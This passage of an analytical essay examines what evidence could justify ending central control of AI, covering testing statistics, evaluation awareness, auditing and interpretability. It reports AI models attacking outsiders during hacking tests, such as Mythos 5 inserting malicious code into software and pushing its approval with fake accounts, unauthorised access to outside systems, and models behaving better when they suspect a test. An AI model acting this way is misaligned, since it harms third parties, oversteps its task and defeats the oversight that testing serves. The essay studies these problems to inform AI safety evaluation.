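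- the company follows the rules;
- its computing power doubles every six months, whatever the regulator does;
- the danger ends once the last system is complete;
- safety knowledge gained from weak systems keeps its full value for stronger ones.

If half the knowledge from weak systems lost its value as AI advanced, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than in the main scenario. Gan also tests when a 12-month pause with extra safety research would reduce risk most. If knowledge keeps its value, the pause should come at the start, even if research becomes three times as productive on stronger systems. If research becomes three times as productive and half the earlier knowledge loses its value, the best time to start is about nine months in. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, which gives only modest support to Bostrom's preference for a late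 pause.

Gan's ceiling is much looser than the applicants', allowing a monthly hazard of about 0.049, or nearly a 5% chance of catastrophe each month. By his formula, a ceiling ten times stricter would raise the minimum productivity from 57% to about 90% of the main scenario's level. A ceiling a hundred times stricter would raise it to about 122%, so the regulator could not keep both promises even if safety research went as well as the main scenario assumes.

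The founding document for central control could contain the same conflict. Suppose it promises both to end control within ten years and to keep control until the risk is below 0.1%. If the risk starts at 10%, safety research must remove at least 37% of the remaining risk each year to meet both conditions. At the 26% assumed in the example, the risk after ten years would be 0.5%, five times the limit. The council would then have to either release AI that failed the safety standard or keep powers it had promised to give up. The drafters could decide which promise would take priority before either side knew how well the research would go.

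## What a record without disasters proves

After five years of central control, the applicants' simplest evidence would be that no catastrophe had happened. Their opponents could reply that nobody can prove a negative, so no quiet period can prove AI safe. *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe* (Standage, 2011) takes this view of technology in general. Standage, a journalist, had often heard people demand proof that some technology would do no harm. He thought such proof impossible, because people can only look for harm, fail to find it, and look again in a different way.

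### When finding nothing is evidence

The saying that you can't prove a negative is wrong as a matter of logic. The philosopher Steven Hales points out in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005) that anyone who proves a claim true has also proved that it is not false, which is a negative. He thinks people who repeat the saying usually mean that a search cannot give certainty. If explorers find no trace of Bigfoot, a believer can always say that it is hiding in the next stand of trees. Hales replies that observation never gives certainty about positive claims either. "All swans are white" looked well supported until people found black swans in Australia.

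The applicants need only a low probability of catastrophe, so they can accept this. How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to find the thing if it was there. A glance around a living room is enough to rule out an elephant, but it provides almost no evidence that there are no fleas.

A search's sensitivity is the chance that it finds a danger that exists. A period without a catastrophe also has a sensitivity, which is the chance that one would have happened by now if AI were dangerous. Suppose the council starts out thinking AI is equally likely to carry no risk or the yearly risk in the first column below.

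| Yearly risk if AI is dangerous | Chance that five years would have revealed it | Confidence that AI is safe after 5 quiet years | After 30 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 63% | 96% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 51% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 50% | 51% |

Five years without a disaster would be good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but would do little to settle whether the risk is 1% a year or close to zero. The applicants' ceiling works out to about 0.01% a year.

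### The rule of three

When n independent trials produce no failures, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the risk of failure per trial at about 3/n. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true risk were higher, a clean record of that length would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

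The council would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000 a year, and writing has existed for only about 5,000 years. The shortcut is too rough for very short records. The exact calculation gives an upper bound of 45% a year after five years without a disaster.

Self-driving cars raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock compared them with human drivers, whose record was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars did sometimes kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or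 about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has since covered nearly the first of those distances. By September 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo calls this an 82% reduction in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

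That is a lot of evidence about injuries, but deaths are much rarer. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo could also collect its evidence by putting cars on the road and counting the crashes, but nobody can measure the rate of AI catastrophes that way.

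### Why testing cannot reach very low risks

Engineers had to decide how much a record without failures proves when they began to put software in charge of aircraft and reactors. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if testers start with no idea of a program's failure rate and it runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and one chance in 11 of running for another 10,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

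By the same formula, five years of central control without a catastrophe imply a one in three chance of ten more such years. The applicants claim a 99.9% chance of a decade without catastrophe, which would take 9,990 catastrophe-free years to support. The rule of three gives a longer period because it requires 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit, while this formula averages over all possible rates of catastrophe.

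People who build dangerous machines rarely start with no idea how safe they are. A December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticises the RAND calculation for this reason. Nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence the developers already had. It usually adds little. Littlewood and Strigini consider testers who want an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only a thousand. They would have to believe roughly that before they started testing. Similarly, most of the applicants' confidence would have to come from their understanding of AI, and the five years without a disaster would add a little.

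Testing many copies of a program at once saves time, but not enough to measure very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider programs that may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy of a program at that limit would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very poor estimate of the rate.

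An AI developer could run far more than 10,000 copies, but the extra copies add evidence only if each one is a separate chance for the failure to appear. A catastrophe might require many copies to act together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, or might depend on an opportunity that none of them has yet had. In either case, a million uneventful conversations would provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than a million.

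Testers can also save time by simulating the situations a program will meet. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system made one decision a month, and each decision took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing could replace more than a million years. But they point out that flight software makes about ten decisions a second and that someone has to check each answer. Looking back after nearly two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then became whether the simulation, and the program that marked the answers, could be trusted. They also complained that people often credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

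Fixing each fault as it appears makes a system much safer at first, but the gains shrink. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and once programmers have removed them, the remaining faults rarely cause failures and are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system that had been tested, by its 40th failure, for 22 times as long as it could then run on average before failing. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. Another researcher found that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so strictly the testers should start the record again after every repair. If developers retrained an AI every few months, no version would ever have a long record.

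Engineers can also combine several safeguards, as nuclear plants do, but this makes failure very rare only if the safeguards fail independently. According to Littlewood and Strigini, when separate teams wrote versions of the same program in experiments, combining the versions improved reliability less than it would have if they had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and an input that was hard for one program tended to be hard for the others. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence by experiment when failures must be this rare. To check that two safeguards fail together only once in a million attempts, testers would need about three million attempts without a joint failure, which is the kind of test they were trying to avoid.

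The applicants might say that their safety method has worked on every model so far. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will work next time. Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99.9% would take 998 successes. Even these figures are generous, because they depend on the next model resembling the earlier ones and on people being able to tell when the method has succeeded.

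The aviation industry's software standard included no numerical requirement for software errors because such low failure rates could not be measured. It called for manufacturers to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that cannot show it. The council would be doing the same if it ended control because every developer had followed an approved procedure.

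### How vets show that a disease has gone

Vets often have to show that a disease is absent, for instance to satisfy trading partners before a region exports cattle. They can't examine every animal, so they decide how common the disease would be if it were present and test enough animals to be likely to find it. Suppose an outbreak would infect at least 1% of the animals and the blood test detects 90% of infected ones. Each randomly chosen animal then has at least a 0.9% chance of revealing the outbreak. If vets test 255 animals, the chance that at least one reveals the outbreak is at least 1 − 0.991^255, or about 90%, which is the sensitivity of the whole survey.

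Now suppose the vets initially think there is a 50% chance the region is free of the disease. A disease-free region always passes the survey if vets recheck any positive result, and an infected region passes 10% of the time. After one clean survey, the probability that the region is disease-free is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91%. It rises to 99% after a second independent clean survey and 99.9% after a third.

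Three surveys can provide much stronger evidence than thousands of years without a disaster because they look for something that would be present if the danger were real. An infected herd contains infected animals on the day the vet arrives, whereas a dangerous AI industry might go decades without a catastrophe. The applicants would therefore do better to search for the causes of a catastrophe, such as models that try to escape supervision, than to count the years since the last one. The searches for the last cases of smallpox followed similar reasoning.

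The vets' arithmetic has conditions that would be hard to meet for AI. Vets can find out how good a blood test is by trying it on animals they know to be infected, but nobody has a set of AI systems known to be catastrophically dangerous. The surveys also have to be independent, and three tests that miss the same problems might be worth little more than one. Vets also have to test more animals when the outbreak they are looking for is smaller. If the disease might infect only 0.1% of animals, they would need to test about 2,560 to keep the same sensitivity. This matters for AI because one dangerous system might be enough for a catastrophe.

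A disease can also come back, so vets lower their confidence between surveys according to how likely it is that someone has brought in an infected animal. New AI models would lower confidence in the same way. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of introducing a new danger, and evaluators give each one a test with 90% sensitivity. Confidence would level off at about 98.8%, however many models pass. To raise that limit, the council would need better tests, more tests of each model, or fewer new models.

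### Quiet under control

The project would have built its record without rivals, and perhaps with its models in sealed buildings under constant watch. The record would not show that those conditions could safely be removed, just as a lack of measles in a vaccinated town does not show that the town can stop vaccinating.

The more effectively AI is controlled, the less a record without disasters shows about whether it would be safe unsupervised. Suppose unsupervised AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe each year, and control prevents nine catastrophes in ten, reducing the risk to 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 41% without control but only 4.9% with it. If control worked perfectly, the record would be clean whether or not AI was dangerous, so it would provide no evidence on the point the applicants have to prove.

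Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. They did not even know how to measure how demanding an environment was. Driving shows how large the differences can be. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the cars' crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and only 35% below in San Francisco. A regulator in San Francisco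 who relied on the Phoenix figures would have greatly overestimated how much the cars reduced crashes. The results varied this much even though one company ran the cars in a single country, and ending central control would change who builds AI, what they build and what they use it for, all at once.

The record is more useful if the project tracks what its controls prevented. In the early test cars that Kalra and Paddock describe, a trained driver sat ready to take over, and engineers could later work out whether the car would have crashed otherwise. The project could likewise log every action its staff or software blocked, and outside examiners could judge what would have followed. Five years with no blocked escape attempts would be better evidence than the same period with no escapes. It would still cover only the project's own models, not those other developers might have built.

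### Survivors always find that they survived

Because no one could observe a record that includes human extinction, some people conclude that humanity's survival is no evidence of how large the risk of extinction has been. This effect is sometimes called the anthropic shadow. Suppose the risk has been either 10% or 0.01% a year for 30 years. The chance of surviving is about 4% in the first case and 99.7% in the second, so survival would normally be strong evidence for the lower risk. But only survivors can assess the risk, and if they take their survival as given, it was certain in both cases and is evidence for neither.

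A well-known objection comes from the philosopher John Leslie, who imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of many expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that the prisoner was alive before the shots, so he could have wondered whether he would survive. People cannot do this for disasters that would have prevented them from existing. If a huge asteroid had struck a million years ago, humans might never have evolved, so any humans who study the Earth's craters will find no recent one of that size, however common such strikes are. Others reject the shadow even in this case, arguing that humans were more likely to appear on a planet with few strikes, so their existence is itself evidence of a low risk. The dispute depends on whether people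 may treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

Most of it matters little for central control. The council's members would have been alive when control began, like the prisoner before the shots, so they could reasonably count their survival as evidence. Five years of survival would be weak evidence, though. The catastrophes in the example application would also often leave witnesses. If AI killed a billion people, for example, about seven billion would remain to record it.

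Survivorship bias could mislead the council in a more ordinary way. If it judged AI developers only by the records of companies still in business, it would leave out any that had closed after a serious accident. It would also need the records of failed companies and cancelled projects.

### Incidents as warnings

If catastrophes are too rare to count, the council could count smaller incidents. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could be enough to test a claim about injuries or crashes, compared with hundreds of millions for deaths. For AI, these incidents might include escapes from test environments, attempts to deceive supervisors, and misuse that caused limited harm.

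Small incidents help predict large ones only if the ratio between them is fairly stable. American drivers have about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a fall in injuries normally suggests a fall in deaths. Self-driving cars might not keep that ratio because they could bring new dangers such as cyberattacks, as Kalra and Paddock note. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. There might be hundreds of minor escapes for every catastrophe, or an AI capable of catastrophe might avoid minor misbehaviour because that would attract attention.

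A falling number of incidents can also mislead. Developers fix the faults that appear most often, so the count should drop even if the rare and most dangerous faults remain. A rising number can mean that people are reporting more. Even road crashes, which leave damaged cars and insurance claims, often go unrecorded. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes.

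People would also have reasons to manipulate the count. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies the conditions under which a treaty on AI should be relaxed. He expects companies that want to build advanced AI to work hard to satisfy any such condition, whatever its purpose, and warns that others may spend resources on keeping a treaty in place after AI has become safe. The companies might hide incidents, and the project might stage them, for example by giving a model an artificial task that was almost certain to make it misbehave and then publishing the result as a near miss.

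Staging incidents and hiding them both weaken the evidence, even when nobody can prove that either happened. Suppose a serious incident has a 60% chance of occurring in a given year if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. An honest report of an incident then makes the odds of danger six times as high. If the project would stage an incident in half of the years without a real one, the chance of a report is 80% if AI is dangerous and 55% if it is safe, so a report makes the odds of danger only about 1.45 times as high. Similarly, a year with no reported incident makes the odds of safety 2.25 times as high if reporting is honest, but only about 1.36 times as high if companies hide half of all incidents.

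Finke notes that easily verified conditions tend to be less accurate measures of risk. A count of incidents is easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish a staged escape from a real one. Investigators would have to examine each incident, with access to the original logs and the power to rerun the model in the same situation. Defining a serious incident before control began would also help, since both sides would want to change the definition once they had seen the count.

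## Testing AI systems that may behave differently when tested

Unlike a cow being tested for disease, an AI system may work out that it is being tested, because it reads everything evaluators give it. A dangerous system that behaves well only in tests will pass them, just as a safe one would.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has already tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by its researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed cases. The applicants would probably present many results like this, and the council would have to decide how much each one should change its mind.

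### How much a pass is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. For a passed test, it is the chance that a safe system passes divided by the chance that a dangerous one does. Multiplying the odds of safety before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose safe systems pass 99% of the time and dangerous ones 90%. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If the council thought a system equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a pass would move the odds of safety from 1:1 to 1.1:1, or a 52% chance that it is safe. If only 10% of dangerous systems passed, the ratio would be 9.9 and the chance would rise to 91%.

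Failing the first test would be much stronger evidence than passing it. Safe systems fail it 1% of the time and dangerous ones 10%, so a failure makes the odds of danger ten times as high and cuts the chance of safety from 50% to 9%. Such a test is worth running because it might reveal a danger, even though a pass is only weak evidence of safety.

A dangerous system could plausibly pass 90% of its tests. It would do so if it recognised 80% of them, behaved well in all of those, and misbehaved in half of the rest.

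Repeating the test helps only if the results are independent. If a safe system is 1.1 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, it would take 49 independent passes to raise the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 99%. But a system that recognised the first test would probably recognise the other 48 too, if they looked similar.

### A blind spot that every test shares

After three clean surveys, the cattle vets were 99.9% sure that a region was free of disease. They assumed that each survey had an independent 10% chance of missing an outbreak. Suppose the council's tests are equally good, except that if AI is dangerous, there is a 5% chance that they all miss the danger for the same reason.

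If the council starts out 50% confident that AI is safe, its confidence after n clean results is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n)). As n grows, 0.1^n shrinks towards zero, so confidence approaches but never exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. The table shows how this limit changes with the chance of a shared blind spot.

| Chance that all tests would miss a danger | Confidence after one clean result | After three | Highest possible |
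|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 87% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 78% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

If a dangerous system would certainly cause a catastrophe, the applicants need to make the council 99.9% confident that their system is safe. If the council starts out 50% confident, the applicants could do so only if the chance that their tests share a blind spot were below about 0.1%. More tests of the same kind would not lower that chance, but a different kind of test might.

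The result also depends on how confident the council was before any tests. A council that started at 90% could reach 99.4% despite a 5% chance of a shared blind spot. Two members who accepted every test result could therefore still disagree if they began with different levels of confidence.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

The most likely weakness shared by different tests is that a system can recognise tests in general, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *EvalDetectBench* using 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or was meant to assess the AI.

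Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored highest among its own. Anthropic's three, for example, scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89 in order of release. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and probably better at recognizing tests.

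The study measured how well models can recognize tests when asked directly. It does not show that they would consider whether they are being tested without being asked, or behave differently if they did. It may also underestimate the ability, because a model could hide it by answering wrongly on purpose, and Li and colleagues did not check for that. They found that about 11% of the variation in how models rated records of real use depended on which AI had produced the record, so small differences between scores mean little.

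Models also distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models as they read test prompts and ordinary ones. A simple classifier given only this activity could distinguish the two kinds of prompt, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale for every model.

The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model's outputs referred to being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. Under central control, the effect of such a refusal would depend on who bore the burden of proof. The refusal would not be evidence of danger, but applicants who bore the burden would lack another piece of evidence they needed.

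### The UK institute's investigation

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. It tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reported that nobody was harmed.

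AISI then tested whether other models would do the same. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, two to five times each. Every exercise had a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model went after an unrelated outsider instead. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model held back.

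| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
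| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never tried to deliver an attack, but the council should find Opus 5.5's result more reassuring. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 usually reasoned that it would be too difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if it became more capable or met an easier target.

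Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Better training and better recognition of tests would each explain the fall in attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute it to training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

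The council could try to separate the explanations by counting only the runs in which a model showed no signs of suspecting a test, but this would leave much less evidence. Suppose a model completed 300 runs without an attack and showed signs of suspicion in 240 of them. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its attack rate would be about 1% using all 300 runs, but about 5% using only the other 60. Even those 60 might include runs in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

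A model may also behave worse if it suspects it is being tested. If it concludes that its targets are simulated, it may attack because it expects nobody to be hurt, and the test will overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. Models can also mistake real situations for simulations. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as part of the simulation, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they are in a simulation during 0.76% of real work inside the company.

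### Asking a model what it would do

Interviewing a model would be a much quicker test than watching it work for hours. AISI compared the two by replaying the July incident without a connection to the internet. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. Into the summary of its earlier work, they inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue or asked it questions.

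After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task instead, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. It stopped in most runs only after the researchers explicitly instructed it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25.

Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions was smaller for some models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The council should therefore give little weight to any evidence from the applicants that a model gives the right answers about harm, since a model that attacks can give the same answers.

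### Differences that involve no concealment

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, accepting bad arguments that its target was simulated because they let it finish the task. For example, it treated a file for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 may not have been hiding anything, and a model that reasons this way can pass tests and later cause harm without planning to deceive its evaluators.

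A test can also mislead because its conditions differ from those after release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and the connection was real, so attacks that would have been harmless in a simulation affected those organisations.

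Anthropic attributes these incidents partly to the models' recklessness and their tendency to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It had reported both problems when it released earlier models, so its tests had found these flaws, but the behaviour it reported was less serious than the incidents.

Anthropic first searched for these incidents in about 141,000 records where it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three. It had overlooked another set of records, which contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. An outsider who saw only the first search could easily have concluded that there were only three incidents.

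Tests can miss some flaws because they are rare. Suppose a flaw causes harm in one conversation in 100,000, and evaluators test a model in 10,000 realistic conversations. They have about a 10% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. If customers then have 10 million conversations with the model each day, the flaw will cause harm about 100 times a day.

Test conditions can also be harsher than real ones. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI's attack rates therefore do not predict what ordinary customers would experience. They may be a better guide to the world after central control, when some developers might release models without any filters.

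If a flaw appears only in unusual conditions, evaluators can test a wider range of conditions and release the model to a few users first. Each round should find more of the flaws they missed. This may not work if the model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is watching, because it could recognise these trials too and behave well during them. A council that did not know which problem it faced would have to guard against both.

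### Searching for planted flaws

AI researchers can test an auditing method by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking auditors, who do not know what the flaw is, to find it. This is partly equivalent to vets trying out a blood test on animals known to be infected.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from March 2025, describes one such exercise, in which several teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. One team could study the training data and question the model without the usual restrictions, and it found the objective even though it could not use one of the main tools for reading the model's internal activity. Another team, which had only the access an ordinary paying developer gets, failed.

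Researchers who already knew the objective then compared eight ways of looking for it. Studying the training data and reading the model's internal activity worked best. Keyword searches worked only for someone who knew what to look for, and an auditor usually wouldn't know that.

This is a reason to make the project hand over its training data and give full access to its models, whoever bears the burden of persuasion. Applicants who could only query a model would be in the same position as the team that failed, and they might honestly report finding nothing.

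A few teams cannot establish how reliable auditing is. To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 90% of planted flaws, auditors would have to find 29 different ones in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. Showing that it finds at least 99% would take 299. Even a perfect score would apply only to the kinds of flaws researchers know how to plant. A flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training might be harder to find, and the training data might contain no obvious trace of it.

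### Reading a model's internal activity

If evaluators could see what a model was computing, they would worry less that it was behaving well only because it was being tested. Making this possible is one aim of interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. Researchers can already read many models' written reasoning, but it may leave out what matters most.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method uses two copies of the model. The first describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description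 has to carry some information about the activity. Training does not directly reward accurate or readable descriptions, so researchers have to check them in other ways.

When Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Counts based on written reasoning, like AISI's, may therefore be too low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it and could succeed without seeing the training data.

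*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic now uses them to monitor its models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

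Lindsey also explains why the work has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops. In five years, the applicants might therefore have better tools but also models whose reasoning is harder to follow.

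Evidence from a model's internals, like a test that most dangerous systems pass, can reveal danger but does little to rule it out. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes this remark and adds that today's tools rely on regularities in how models represent concepts. If a superintelligent model represented concepts differently, the tools might find nothing because they no longer worked.

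An imperfect tool could still raise the limit that a shared blind spot places on confidence. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that every behavioural test would miss a danger, and that reading the model's internal activity would catch half of those cases. The council's highest possible confidence would rise from 95.2% to 97.6%. To reach 99.9%, the tool would have to catch about 98% of the dangers that every other test missed. Nobody has measured how often today's tools would do that. The obvious first step would be to try them on models with deliberately planted flaws.

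### Whether evidence from weaker models carries over

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, expects some of the most important evidence to come too late. In his October 2026 essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

In a June interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. One reason to expect one is that people can check most of what today's models do, at least with effort, but might be unable to check the work of a system that understood its task much better than they did. Methods that relied on human checking could then succeed on every model up to that point and fail on the next.

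The opposing view is that evidence accumulates. Each new model lets researchers test whether their methods still work, and models that already deceive people or attack outsiders let them study those problems before the stakes become extreme. One could support this view with Amodei's claim that researchers learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. If researchers repeatedly predicted correctly how each new model would behave, they would have some reason to trust their predictions about the next one.

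AISI's results give some support to both sides. GPT-5.5's attack rate of 0% would have been a poor basis for predicting the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol (7%) and GPT-6 Astra (32%). But its written reasoning contained a warning sign, because when GPT-5.5 held back, it usually did so on the grounds that an attack was impractical rather than wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why more capable models attacked more often. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

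The disagreement matters even if a phase shift is unlikely. Suppose tests of weaker models would make the council 99.9% confident that the next model is safe, but there is a 20% chance of a phase shift that would make those tests worthless and return its confidence to 50%. The council's overall confidence should then be 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 90%. For it to be 99.9% confident overall, the chance of a phase shift could be no more than 0.2%, even if the tests were otherwise conclusive.

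Irving's objection is easier to answer under a single project than under a treaty that caps computation, because the project could build a stronger system in a secure setting and test it before giving up control. But the project would have to take the dangerous step of building the system before testing it, and the system might be better than any earlier one at recognising a test.

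## Safety cases, mathematical proof and expert agreement

The council cannot decide whether to end control from test results alone, because someone has to explain how the results support the claim. The applicants could write a structured argument, offer a mathematical proof, or point to agreement among experts.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare now use it.

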